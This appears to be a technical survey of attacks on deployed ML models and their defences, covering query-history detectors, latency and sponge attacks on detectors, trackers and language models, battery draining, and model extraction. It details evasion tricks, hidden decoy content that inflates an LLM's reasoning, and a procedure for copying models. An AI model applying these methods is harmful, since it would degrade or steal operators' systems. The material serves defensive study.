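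In their June 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues propose a second test that uses the model's scores. The detector collects a group of at least 15 similar queries, records the label the model gave the first one, and lists the score for that label across the group. In a still scene, the scores might vary slightly at random, for example 0.95, 0.94, 0.96, 0.95. In an attack, the scores tend to drift because each query depends on earlier answers, for example 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86.

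The Ljung–Box test measures whether successive values depend on one another. For n scores, it calculates

Q = n(n + 2) Σ r_j² / (n − j)

where r_j is the correlation between scores j places apart and the sum runs from j = 1 to a chosen maximum. A large Q is unlikely if the scores are independent. The detector flags the group if independent scores would produce a Q this large less than 2.5 percent of the time.

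The detector's true-positive rate averaged 1.00 and its false-positive rate 0.06 over five attacks on ordinary photographs. It did worst against the Boundary Attack, with rates of 0.98 and 0.09. On small images, the false-positive rate was zero. Lee and colleagues define the false-positive rate first as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags and later as the share of flags that are wrong. They probably used the first definition, because under their later definitions the true-positive and false-positive rates would add up to 1.

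On that reading, a 6 percent rate would produce 8,640 false flags an hour from the warehouse cameras, or more than two a second, so the gateway could not stop the belt for each one. If staff uploaded 1,000 photographs a day, about 60 would be wrongly flagged, which might be tolerable if a flag only delayed the answer or made it less detailed.

The camera stills in that test arrived in random order, which removes any gradual change. In a separate test with successive stills, the detector flagged none of 100 sequences. This is encouraging, but with so few sequences the true rate of flagging could still be as high as about 3 percent. Scores can drift for harmless reasons, as when a person walks slowly towards a camera or the light fades in the evening. Before relying on the detector, an operator should run it on several full days of local video.

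### Hiding the detector's rounding from the attacker

Lee and colleagues also found a weakness in Blacklight's hashes. Since changing one value changes the hash of a whole fragment, an attacker need only alter one pixel in each fragment by the width of a bin. The picture remains recognisable, but few hashes match. A Boundary Attack modified in this way evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings.

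An alternative, salted randomised quantisation, makes the rounding harder to predict. The guard adds a secret number, the salt, to every colour value before sorting it into bins, so an attacker doesn't know exactly where the bin edges are. It also occasionally rounds a value up at random, so the same image can produce different fingerprints, and an attacker probing the detector's limits gets inconsistent results. The bins are 80 levels wide instead of 50, so evasion takes larger changes. However, a change of a full bin width crosses an edge wherever the edges lie, so the salt alone would not stop the single-pixel trick.

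OARS produced no successful adversarial examples against this design in 50,000 queries per image, on 20 images from each of two sets. The test may have been weak, because the same OARS attacks also failed every time against ordinary Blacklight on small images. In that setting, Li, Zhang and colleagues recorded success rates of 82 percent for HopSkipJump and 98 percent for the Boundary Attack, although they allowed up to 100,000 queries. Lee and colleagues also ran OARS only against the similarity check, so they did not test an attacker who tries to disguise the drift in the scores, perhaps by mixing in extra copies of earlier images.

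The design stores fragments in Bloom filters, which are compact tables used to check whether an item is present, with occasional errors. It needs little memory, about 7.5 megabytes for the filters and up to 17.9 megabytes for the stored scores. Processing took about 5 milliseconds per photograph on a server processor. But each filter had a maximum size of 100,000, and each photograph adds 75 fragments. If that limit refers to fragments, a filter would be full after about 1,300 photographs, or a little over two minutes at ten photographs a second.

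### Attacks that leave too little history

A query history cannot reveal an adversarial example prepared entirely offline. An attacker can also do most of the preparation offline and finish with a few queries. Zheng and colleagues tested this with adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker adds a pattern to images to make someone else's model perform a different task. Preparing the pattern on a substitute model beforehand reduced the number of queries to the target model and made detection less effective.

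If a vendor ships the same model on every gateway, an attacker with access to several can also avoid detection by dividing the queries among them. Query provenance analysis examines a graph only once it contains about 15 queries, so the average Square attack, with 346 queries, could escape examination if it were spread over 25 gateways, with no more than 14 queries to each. To detect such an attack, the gateways could share their hashes, which reveal less than the photographs, but they would then depend on a network connection. Giving each device a slightly different model, as Zhang and colleagues propose, would make answers from one gateway less useful against another.

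An attacker can wait for the detector to delete its record of past queries and then continue. Li, Zhang and colleagues clear this record every 24 hours and estimate that an attacker who stopped just before each detection would need 333 days on average. That average includes some very slow attacks. By the same calculation, Square would need about 20 days on ordinary photographs. SurFree would need about four days on small images, where it took 167 queries and went undetected for about the first 45.

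If the guard instead keeps a fixed number of queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending unrelated pictures. Chen and colleagues calculate that their best attack would take about 970,000 queries against a history of 10,000. At two queries a second, that is more than five days, so a quota makes even a short history more useful. The guard should give each source its own share of the memory, or one client could erase another's records.

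A restart erases any history held only in working memory. An attacker who can crash the model server or cut its power therefore doesn't have to wait for the daily reset. Saving the shortened hashes to disk would prevent this. It would write only about 4 kilobytes a second, but constant small writes can wear out the cheap memory cards in some edge devices. The guard can reduce the wear by saving the hashes in batches every few minutes, and a crash would then erase only those added since the last save.

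## Capping the computation one input can cause

A latency attack makes a model do far more work than usual. A single input can be enough, so the attack may leave no suspicious series of queries. Gu and colleagues, in their survey of latency attacks, compare this to an older attack on ordinary software, in which a short piece of text makes a badly written pattern search run for a very long time.

A quota on requests doesn't help much. The warehouse gateway normally spends 20 milliseconds on an image, so the cameras' 40 frames take up 800 milliseconds of every second and leave 200 for queries. The contractor's app may send two images a second. If each takes 200 milliseconds to process, the app uses 400 milliseconds of every second, twice what is available, without exceeding its quota. The model's answers may also stay correct, so checking its accuracy might not reveal the attack.

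### Inputs that leave no zeros to skip

Each layer of a neural network passes numbers, called activations, to the next. Many activations are zero, because a common step in these networks replaces every negative value with zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications to save time and energy. A sponge example is an input that makes the network use more time and energy, usually by leaving as few zeros as possible. An attacker can find one by gradient descent, as for an ordinary adversarial example, but with the aim of maximising the number of non-zero activations.

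*Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Shumailov and colleagues, who increased the response time of Microsoft's online translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. However, Gu and colleagues note that most of the effect on language models came from longer inputs and outputs, not from fewer zero activations for the hardware to skip. On image classifiers, a later study measured at most about 3 percent more energy use and could not reproduce the original results.

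Whether missing zeros matter depends largely on the hardware. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip individual zeros, so missing zeros don't add to their work. On chips that do skip them, the extra work is limited. If a chip normally skips 60 percent of its multiplications, an input with no zeros would need 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many. An operator can plan for this by timing the model with zero-skipping turned off, if the chip allows it, and checking that the system still meets its deadline.

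### Phantom boxes in an object detector

An object detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates:

1. Discard boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, and sort the rest by confidence.
2. Keep the most confident box and delete every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount.
3. Repeat step 2 with the boxes that remain, until none are left to check.

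If a worker in the aisle produces 20 overlapping boxes, the first pass of non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes 19 of them, leaving few comparisons to make. An attacker instead makes the detector propose thousands of small boxes, spread out so that few overlap. If none overlap, NMS compares every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes.

Groundswell, an attack that Gu and colleagues describe, raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000. This raised the maximum number of comparisons from 5,050 to about 180 million. Yet the total time per image rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, presumably because the graphics processor makes many comparisons at once. The attack was easy to notice because the detector lost 82 percent of the objects it had found before. With a milder version, the detector still found 64 percent of those objects, but the time per image rose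 to only 24.0 milliseconds.

Some newer detectors don't need NMS, because developers train them to output one box per object. But the tracker that receives their boxes may still be vulnerable.

### Phantom objects in a tracker

A tracker links the boxes in successive frames so that each person or vehicle keeps one identity. For every frame, it predicts where each known object should be, compares these predictions with the new boxes, and starts a new track for any box without a match. It also keeps unmatched tracks, typically for 30 frames, in case someone who walked behind a shelf reappears. Comparing m tracks with n boxes takes m × n steps.

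*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits the tracker's memory. The attack divides the picture into regions and fills one of them with phantom boxes until the tracker accepts them as objects. It then moves to another region, where the boxes match no existing track and so create new tracks. It returns to each region just before the old tracks expire, to keep them from being deleted.

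Limiting the number of boxes per frame doesn't prevent tracks from building up across frames. If the detector reports at most 500 boxes and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames, the pool could in theory reach 30 × 500 = 15,000 tracks. In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the released attack code with these settings on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful board for vehicles and robots. The average pool grew from 20.5 to 1,677.7 tracks, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds per frame.

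To use SlowTrack, an attacker needs white-box access to the detector, though not to the tracker's settings, and has to alter many frames in the right order. One photograph from the contractor's app could slow NMS, but a SlowTrack attacker must intercept traffic between the camera and gateway, control the camera, or upload video to a service that accepts it. Message authentication blocks the first of these routes.

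In a driving simulator, SlowTrack caused crashes far more often than earlier latency attacks, which had a crash rate of about 30 percent. Ma and colleagues report SlowTrack's crash rate as about 95 percent in their abstract but 70 percent in their introduction.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked trackers behind three detectors that don't use NMS. They computed one fixed pattern per detector in advance and added it to every frame. The detectors' running time stayed within 1 percent of normal, but the trackers' running time rose. When the pattern changed colour values by at most 8 levels out of 255, the whole system took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with ByteTrack, a common tracker, and missed no 33-millisecond deadlines. At 32 levels, which would be much easier to see, one system with a different tracker ran 13.54 times slower and missed every deadline.

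### Prompts that prolong an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and stops when it produces an end marker. These tokens are words or word fragments, unrelated to the tokens in a token bucket. Each one requires another run of the model, so an attacker can increase the computation by delaying the end marker.

Engorgio, another attack in Gu and colleagues' survey, searches for prompts that make the end marker unlikely. These prompts made answers two to 13 times as long, usually reaching more than 90 percent of the configured length limit. Finding one reusable prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters took about 165 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Prompts made on a base model also made the answers of models fine-tuned from it 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. This matters for on-site servers because many run open models that anyone can download and test prompts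 on.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and an attacker can prolong these steps as well as the answer. In tests of the ReasoningBomb attack, these models produced 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as for ordinary questions. A small server that generates 30 tokens a second would need more than ten minutes for one such response.

An attacker can cause extra computation without sending the prompt. OverThink hides a decoy puzzle in public content that the model later reads while answering someone else's question. The model works through the puzzle, using up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, and still answers the question correctly. If an honest employee's request leads a hospital's server to read such a document, a per-source quota would count the extra tokens against that employee.

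### When a slower stage makes the system late

Attack papers often report how much one stage slows down, but a vehicle or conveyor depends on the total time. Let f be the attacked stage's share of the normal running time and A the factor by which that stage slows down. If the stages run one after another and the others take as long as before, then

end-to-end slowdown = 1 + f(A − 1)

With a normal total time T and a deadline D, the system is late only if

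A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

For example, suppose a system normally takes 30 milliseconds, has a deadline of 50 milliseconds, and spends a tenth of its time in the tracker, so f = 0.1. The system misses its deadline only if the tracker slows down by a factor of more than 1 + (0.667/0.1), or about 7.7. A fivefold slowdown would raise the total to only 42 milliseconds.

Gu and colleagues report that the SlowTrack attack slowed the tracking stage 453.8-fold on average but the whole camera pipeline 28.4-fold. By the formula, tracking would normally have taken about 6 percent of the pipeline's time. Both figures depend on the set-up. In the TrackShield tests, the same attack slowed tracking about 43-fold and the whole pipeline about 4.5-fold.

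In their 2025 study EVADE, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit tested the four published NMS attacks that have public code on 15 versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. The attacks did not carry over from one version or model size to another, so an attacker would have to know exactly which detector the device runs. When NMS ran on a GPU, none of the attacks could produce enough candidate boxes to exceed time budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a CPU, NMS could take 2 seconds in an older YOLO that admits up to 25,000 candidates, but it stayed below 500 milliseconds in a newer one with a limit of 8,000.

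Gu and colleagues point out that the hardware result was partly calculated. The EVADE team timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and did not run every attack on every device. The time budgets are also generous for machines that must react quickly. Groundswell's 41.4 milliseconds is well below 100 milliseconds, but it would be too slow for a camera running at 30 frames a second. An operator with a tight deadline should time the actual device instead of relying on the study's general conclusion.

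The formula also covers only one frame at a time. The warehouse gateway spends 80 percent of its time on camera frames, so with a lasting slowdown of more than 1.25-fold, it could not process frames as fast as they arrive. The backlog would keep growing, even if the slowdown looked harmless for any single frame.

### Capping what enters a stage

An admission cap limits how many items enter an expensive stage, which bounds the work in that stage. An emission cap limits how many results leave a stage. It protects later stages, but the stage itself has usually done all its work by the time the cap applies.

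The Ultralytics software, which many developers use to run YOLO, has both an admission cap and an emission cap. It sorts the candidate boxes, admits at most 30,000 to NMS, and then reports at most 300 detections. The admission cap never takes effect in the YOLO versions that EVADE examined, because these models propose fewer than 30,000 boxes. In the EVADE tests, lowering the emission cap from 300 to 10 reduced the detections reported under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. NMS still had to compare just as many candidates as before, so this reduction does not show that the defence worked.

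An operator can therefore limit NMS by lowering the admission cap. With 1,000 candidates, NMS makes at most 499,500 comparisons instead of 180 million. Gu and colleagues found no published measurements of how NMS time under attack changes with this cap, so an operator needs to test its benefit on the particular device.

Either cap can discard real objects. A limit of ten detections is enough for a quiet aisle but too low for a loading bay at shift change. Because the software keeps the boxes with the highest confidence, it tends to drop people who are far away or partly hidden. An attacker can make this worse by giving phantom boxes high confidence, which displace real people's boxes. The operator should set the cap somewhat above the highest count in several days of busy local video, and the gateway should treat a stage that reaches its cap as a fault and stop the belt.

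A time limit catches slowdowns of any kind, but results that would have been late are lost. Ultralytics applies one limit to a whole batch of images and abandons the rest of the batch when time runs out. If the gateway put uploaded photographs and camera frames in the same batch, one malicious photograph could use up the time and leave several camera frames unprocessed. The gateway should therefore batch uploads separately.

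### How TrackShield limits a tracker's work

TrackShield is a set of controls inside the tracker, where SlowTrack's phantom objects accumulate. Gu and colleagues built it into ByteTrack, which matches tracks to boxes in three rounds per frame. For each frame, TrackShield does the following:

1. It applies a hard cap before each round, admitting only a fixed number of tracks and boxes. It prefers long-established tracks and high-confidence boxes. The caps come from the 99th percentile of the counts in normal video, and in the main test they allowed at most 564 track-box pairs per frame.
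2. It records six measures: the number of tracks, the change in that number since the last frame, the number of unmatched boxes, the number of tracks multiplied by the number of boxes, and the shares of admitted tracks and of admitted boxes that found a match.
3. It compares each measure x with its normal level μ by calculating z = (x − μ)/s, where s reflects how much the measure usually varies. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the rises in the four counts and the falls in the two shares. A score above 6 marks the frame as suspicious.
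4. If the frame is suspicious, it allows at most 15 new tracks, starting with the most confident boxes.
5. If at least three of the last five frames were suspicious, it deletes every track that shows two of three warning signs: an age of less than three frames, fewer than two matches, or a confidence below 0.3.

The monitor uses counts instead of running times, so a hot processor or another busy program doesn't trigger it. Suspicious frames don't update the normal levels, which makes it harder for an attacker to shift them. The hard cap works whether or not the monitor detects the attack.

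On the Jetson AGX Orin, the controls had the following effects on SlowTrack:

| Condition | Average tracks in pool | Average tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor with new-track limit and pruning | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, hard cap only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
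| Attack, all controls | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The hard cap reduced tracking time the most, but most frames were still late when it was used alone. It keeps excess tracks out of the matching without deleting them, and in this version of ByteTrack many of them never expire, so the tracker still has to store them and predict their positions. The pool of tracks kept growing throughout the test, so a longer attack would probably have caused longer delays. Pruning solves this by deleting the phantom tracks.

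Without an attack, the controls add about a millisecond per frame and reduce accuracy only slightly. A standard tracking score, which counts missed objects, false objects and swapped identities, fell from 57.57 to 56.51 percent, although the hard cap excluded something on 11.2 percent of the frames. Setting the anomaly threshold too low reduces accuracy much more. When Gu and colleagues lowered it from 6 to 4, the monitor reacted to almost every normal frame, and the score fell to 17.43 percent.

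TrackShield keeps the tracker fast under attack but does not make it useful. The defended tracker missed 12,047 of 12,075 real objects, while the undefended one missed 8,263 and reported 189,508 false ones. The defended tracker misses so many partly because every new track is young and has few matches, so sustained pruning deletes real people as soon as they enter the picture. If the warehouse used such a tracker to control the conveyor, an attack could make the aisle appear empty in every frame while the tracker still ran on time. The gateway would have to stop the belt whenever pruning began.

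A cap also leaves any work done before it exposed. Some trackers run a small neural network on every box to recognise people by their appearance. With one of these trackers, TrackShield reduced tracking time under attack only from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame, of which the appearance network took about 10.85. A cap between the detector and the tracker would limit this work. Gu and colleagues tested one against TrackFlood, and it brought the whole system to within 3 percent of its normal running time. But it admitted only 42 to 67 percent of the detections in ordinary video, a large loss given that the attack had caused no missed deadlines with ByteTrack.

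Nobody has tested TrackShield against an attacker who re-optimised SlowTrack to evade it. The limit on matching work would still hold, but such an attacker might avoid the monitor or target a stage the cap doesn't cover. Zonghua Gu, the survey's lead author, also co-wrote TrackFlood, TrackShield and GateDrain (the attack on offloading), so the survey's support for admission caps rests partly on Gu's own experiments.

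### Token and time limits for language models

For a language model, a limit on output tokens caps the computation spent generating the answer, because each token takes one run of the model. The software that runs the model must enforce this limit. An instruction to be brief can shorten ordinary answers considerably, but the model may not follow it and a malicious client can remove it. Detecting hostile prompts is not a reliable substitute because ReasoningBomb evaded the detectors in its own tests at least 98.4 percent of the time.

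The limit should suit the task. Gu and colleagues cite a check of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. At 30 tokens a second, one request can occupy a small server for about 17 seconds if the limit is 500 tokens, or about 11 minutes if it is 20,000.

Legitimate users lose the end of any answer that exceeds the limit. With a reasoning model they may get no answer, because the model can reach the limit before it finishes reasoning. A separate, lower limit on the reasoning leaves room for an answer, though answers to hard questions will worsen most. The operator can look at a few weeks of normal use and choose a limit that only a small share of answers would reach.

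An output limit doesn't cover reading the prompt, so prompts need a maximum length as well. It also doesn't cap the total if the model can call other software repeatedly. In one attack, altered descriptions of the available tools led models into chains of calls that used more than 60,000 tokens, so the server should count tokens over the whole task. Another attack filled the memory that a server shares among its active requests, and other users waited 20 to 280 times as long for their first word. Limiting how many requests each source can have open at once would make this second attack harder.

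A time limit is a useful backstop because it also covers delays that token counts don't reflect. However, a legitimate request can exceed the limit because the server is busy, so a user may lose an answer because of someone else's attack. The guard can share capacity more fairly by deducting the tokens each request uses from its source's token bucket. A client that asks for one very long answer would then wait longer before its next request.

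### Retraining, resizing and pruning

Other defences weaken attacks without capping the computation an input can cause. Adversarial training, for example, can teach a detector to ignore phantom boxes. Gu and colleagues report that it raised the speed of a detector under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX, a smaller board than the AGX Orin. That is fast enough for a camera that records 30 frames a second, but the operator must be able to retrain the model.

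Resizing each image by a varying amount before detection can disturb a carefully placed pattern. This cut NMS time by 90.18 percent on one attacked detector. Resizing is easy to add to an existing device, but an attacker may be able to plan for it, as with the image transformations in the GateDrain tests.

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least, so every input needs less computation. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues, 2025) tested pruning on models that recognise a wearer's movements. Removing 10 percent of the neurons clearly reduced energy use and delay while keeping accuracy similar, but heavier pruning made the models less accurate. This is only indirect evidence about attacks over a network, because the attacker in the study had tampered with the models during training. The team also measured energy on a desktop computer, where some readings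 were close to zero.

### Draining a battery

A battery-powered sensor can fail by draining its battery, even if it meets every deadline. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) studied spiking neural networks (SNNs), which process brief pulses and use very little energy when few pulses arrive. With white-box access, they tailored each input to cause extra pulses. This increased the number of internal operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, while the network gave the same answer at least 98 percent of the time.

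Tailoring an input can take minutes, which is too slow for a live sensor. Raptis and Stratigopoulos computed a single fixed pattern in about a minute and applied it to every input, but this raised the number of operations by only 9 to 24 percent. They estimated energy from the number of operations and did not measure it on a chip. If energy use rose by 9 percent, the battery would run out about 8 percent sooner, or less if the radio and the sensor use much of the power.

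Waking the device more often could do far more damage. Suppose a sensor has a battery of 10 watt-hours, or 36,000 joules, which must last a year, and each run of its model takes 10 millijoules. If nothing else used power, the battery could power about 9,900 runs a day, or one every nine seconds. An attacker who triggers ten runs a second would use up a day's worth of energy in under 17 minutes.

The guard can enforce a daily energy budget like a request quota, subtracting each run's expected energy use from what remains. When the budget runs out, the sensor stops answering until the next day. This saves the battery, but an attacker can use up the budget every day and leave honest clients without answers. The sensor should therefore reserve enough energy for its own scheduled readings and let outside requests use only the rest.

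## Making a model harder to copy through its answers

A client can copy a model without slowing it down or causing errors. In query-based model extraction, the attacker uses only the model's answers, so encrypting the stored model file doesn't help. Half of the defences that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed address theft of intellectual property, but several of the main ones, such as protected hardware and obfuscation, guard the model itself and not its answers.

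### How an attacker trains a copy

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, describe a general procedure for copying an image classifier f:

1. Collect some starting images, preferably real ones of the kind the model normally receives.
2. Send them to the model and record its answers f(x).
3. Train a substitute model f′ on these pairs by lowering the average of L(f′(x), f(x)), so that the substitute learns to give the same answers.
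4. Create new images by changing the earlier ones to x + λ·sign(∇L), where the gradient comes from the substitute.
5. Send the new images, add the answers to the collection and retrain. Repeat until the query budget runs out.

Step 4 is a single large step of projected gradient descent. It moves each image towards the boundary between two labels, where the substitute is most likely to be wrong. If every round doubles the collection, 100 starting images become 102,400 after ten rounds.

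Whether a copy is successful depends on the attacker's purpose. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) separates task accuracy, or doing the original job well, from fidelity, or giving the same answers as the target on normal inputs, including its mistakes. A functionally equivalent copy would match the target on every possible input. Suppose the target and the copy each label 95 percent of photographs correctly. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every photograph, but if their mistakes never overlap, they agree on only 90 percent. A competitor who wants a working product may accept either copy, since both are equally accurate.

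### Solving a small model exactly

With a simple enough model, the attacker can calculate the parameters and skip the training. Consider a model on a factory gateway that estimates the probability of a machine fault from temperature x₁ and vibration x₂, both measured relative to a normal level:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so every probability the model returns gives the attacker one linear equation in the three unknowns. Three well-chosen queries are enough:

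| Input (x₁, x₂) | Returned p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | b = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 1 | w₂ = 3 |

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that Tramèr and other researchers showed in 2016 that many commercial prediction services leaked enough information, for example through confidence values, for attackers to extract linear models and decision trees efficiently. Extracting a linear model with n inputs takes n + 1 queries.

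If the gateway rounds p to one decimal place, the same three queries give b = −2.2, w₁ = 1.35 and w₂ = 3.04, which are close but no longer exact. If it returns only "fault" or "no fault", the attacker can still find the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval. Twenty halvings locate it to within a millionth of the interval's original length. This reveals the ratios between the parameters but not their overall size, which has no effect on the label.

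Deep networks are harder to copy this way. The smallest network Juuti and colleagues attacked had 486,011 parameters in several layers. After 102,400 queries, a method carried over from the 2016 work produced a copy that agreed with it on only 6.3 percent of test images.

### How many queries a copy takes

Juuti and colleagues did far better with the training procedure. They copied a classifier of handwritten digits and one of road signs, starting with ten real images per class. Agreement in the table is an average that weights rare and common classes equally.

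| Target and method | Queries | Agreement with the target | Adversarial examples that caused a chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, real images only | 100 | 82.9% | 6.5% |
| Digits, with gradient-based variations | 102,400 | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| Road signs, real images only | 430 | 32.0% | 16.9% |
| Road signs, with gradient-based variations | 110,880 | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Road signs, with random colour changes | 110,880 | 62.5% | 27.5% |

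Real images were much more useful than synthetic ones. With 50 real digits per class (500 queries), agreement reached 93 percent. The contractor photographs the warehouse every day and would have plenty of suitable pictures. The gateway's object detector also returns several boxes per photograph, which probably gives a copier more information than a single label would.

These counts are a rough guide to a modern detector, because they come from small images and from substitutes trained from scratch, while an attacker today can start from a publicly available model that already recognises common objects. Researchers still use the 2018 attacks as a test. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), for example, applies them to networks whose answers vary randomly. Compared with copies of ordinary networks, the copies of these networks agreed less with their targets on digits, about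 as much on pictures of clothing, and slightly more on small colour photographs.

More queries don't always produce a better copy. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) studied models that classify points in a network, such as accounts linked by transactions. For one family of attacks, fidelity rose quickly, then levelled off once the attacks had used about half of the study's standard query budget. *SoK* (2026) recommends reporting how fidelity grows with the number of queries, because the final figure alone may not show whether an attack needed a few queries or millions.

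In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison for language models. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the answers of a related model, Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion. The table shows average accuracy on six standard tests and how similar the copy's answers are to the target's, where 1 means identical and 0 is about what unrelated sentences score.

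| Attack | Accuracy after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries | Similarity after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD, which trains directly on the answers | 60.7%, 61.1%, 60.5% | 0.34, 0.34, 0.14 |
| SODA, which trains the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own | 60.9%, 61.1%, 61.4% | 0.34, 0.34, 0.16 |
| Model Leeching, which keeps only the final answer from each reply | 61.7%, 61.1%, 56.3% | 0.34, 0.07, −0.01 |
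| QEDKS, which generates its own questions and follow-ups | 59.9%, 59.1%, 57.7% | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 |

A hundredfold increase in queries barely improved any copy and made several worse. The SeqKD copy, for instance, became highly repetitive. The 8-billion-parameter model could already answer questions well before it was used in the attack, so its accuracy on general tests is a poor measure of what it learned from the target. A model that a hospital has trained on its own records contains more specific knowledge that an attacker could copy, and these results don't show how many queries that would take.

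### Using the copy to prepare other attacks

An attacker with a copy has something close to white-box access and can prepare adversarial examples offline. In the road-sign results, even the copy that agreed with its target less than half the time produced adversarial examples that caused the chosen wrong answer 84.8 percent of the time. When any wrong answer would do, five real images per class and 215 queries to a model that returned only labels were enough for a 91 percent success rate. The changes to the images were large, at up to 64 levels out of 255, or eight times the usual limit. A person would probably notice them, but nobody looks at most images that reach a gateway.

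The attack works best if the copy has the same architecture as the target. When Juuti and colleagues paired digit classifiers of different sizes, success rates were lower for 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, often by more than half. Keeping the architecture secret helps, but many edge products use a well-known public detector that an attacker could easily guess.

A close copy of a model also creates a privacy risk, because an attacker can use it to find out more easily whether a particular person's data was in the original model's training set (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, *SoK*, 2024). This matters for models trained on medical or biometric records.

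### How much time a rate limit buys

If a rate limit allows each source R queries a second and the attacker controls k sources, N queries take about N/(kR) seconds. At one query a second per source, 100,000 queries take about 28 hours from one source and about 17 minutes from 100. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats copying through many accounts as the main current threat to commercial language models.

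A single edge device limits this speed-up because its hardware is slow. The warehouse gateway can answer only about ten queries a second while it processes the camera frames, so 100,000 queries would take 2.8 hours however many identities the attacker used. But an attacker who could query 100 identical gateways could send 1,000 queries to each and finish in 17 minutes at one query a second per gateway.

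With a daily quota of 200 photographs, one client needs 500 days to send 100,000. However, the same client could send 500 real photographs by the third day, and 500 were enough for 93 percent agreement in the digit experiment. A quota low enough to prevent this would also interfere with the contractor's normal work.

### Returning less detail

The simplest change to the answers is to return only labels, or scores rounded to one decimal place, which takes almost no computation. It also forces an attacker searching for an adversarial example to use a label-only method, which often needs more queries.

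Returning only labels, without probabilities, does little to stop copying. In Juuti and colleagues' tests, copies trained on full probabilities agreed with the original model at most 3 percentage points more often than copies trained on labels. Withholding probabilities had a larger effect on adversarial examples. With 50 real images per class, it cut the share that caused a chosen wrong answer from 35 to 25 percent for road signs and from 20 to 16 percent for digits. An attacker can get around this control by simply training on the labels.

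Without scores, honest clients can't tell which answers to treat with caution. The contractor's app, for example, could no longer ask for a second photograph when the detector's confidence is only 55 percent. The gateway could instead return a word such as "uncertain" when the score is below a fixed threshold. An attacker could use this to work out roughly where the boundary lies, but much less precisely than with a score. The conveyor's own control software can keep the full scores because it runs on the operator's side.

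Some systems also explain their answers, for example by listing which measurements mattered most. Making these explanations less detailed may not help either. *Cutpurse* (2026) tested a service that withheld the cut-off values in its explanations. On two datasets that contained only categorical data, where such values carry no useful information, this barely hindered an existing attack. The server may also run the model many times to explain one answer, so the guard should count each run against the client's quota.

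### Adding misleading noise to the scores

A guard can return wrong scores chosen to harm any model trained on them. Nayan and colleagues describe one such defence, Prediction Poisoning. A copier's training follows a gradient calculated from the returned probabilities, so the defence picks probabilities that turn this gradient as far as possible from its correct direction. They report that it lowers a copy's accuracy by up to 65 percent and the original model's accuracy by 1 to 2 percent.

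An attacker can remove most such noise by discarding the scores. Suppose the model assigns 0.90 to "worker", 0.07 to "pallet" and 0.03 to "empty aisle", and the guard changes these to 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. These changes mislead a client that uses the scores, but "worker" is still the top answer. *D-ADD* (2025) concludes that noise which preserves the top answer gives almost no protection against attacks that train on labels alone.

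Noise that sometimes changes the top answer would affect label-only copying too, but it would also give honest clients wrong answers, which no operator should accept for a model that stops a conveyor. If the noise is freshly random for each query, an attacker can also reduce its effect by sending the same image several times and taking the average score or the most common label. The guard can prevent this by deriving the noise from the image and a secret key, so that a repeated image gets the same answer.

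Language models can be defended in an equivalent way, with the server rewriting or adjusting its answers to make them less useful for training a copy. Liu and colleagues tested three such methods against three attacks, using a different pair of models from those in the table. The largest drop in a copy's accuracy was from 63.3 to 59.8 percent. The other changes were about 1 point or less, and two of the nine copies improved slightly. One of the methods writes a complete answer and then rewrites it, which would roughly double the wait on a small on-site server.

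### Detecting an unusual set of queries

PRADA, the detector that gives Juuti and colleagues' paper its name, looks for signs that a client is generating its queries artificially. Unlike the similarity detectors used against adversarial searches, it examines the overall pattern of distances between queries. For each client, it does the following:

1. It runs the model on the new image and finds the label c.
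2. It measures the distance from the image to the nearest stored image with the same label, and adds this distance to a list D.
3. It stores the image only if the distance exceeds a threshold, which is the mean of earlier distances between stored images minus one standard deviation. This keeps near-duplicates out of memory.
4. Once D holds more than 100 distances, it removes extreme values and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

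The test uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic

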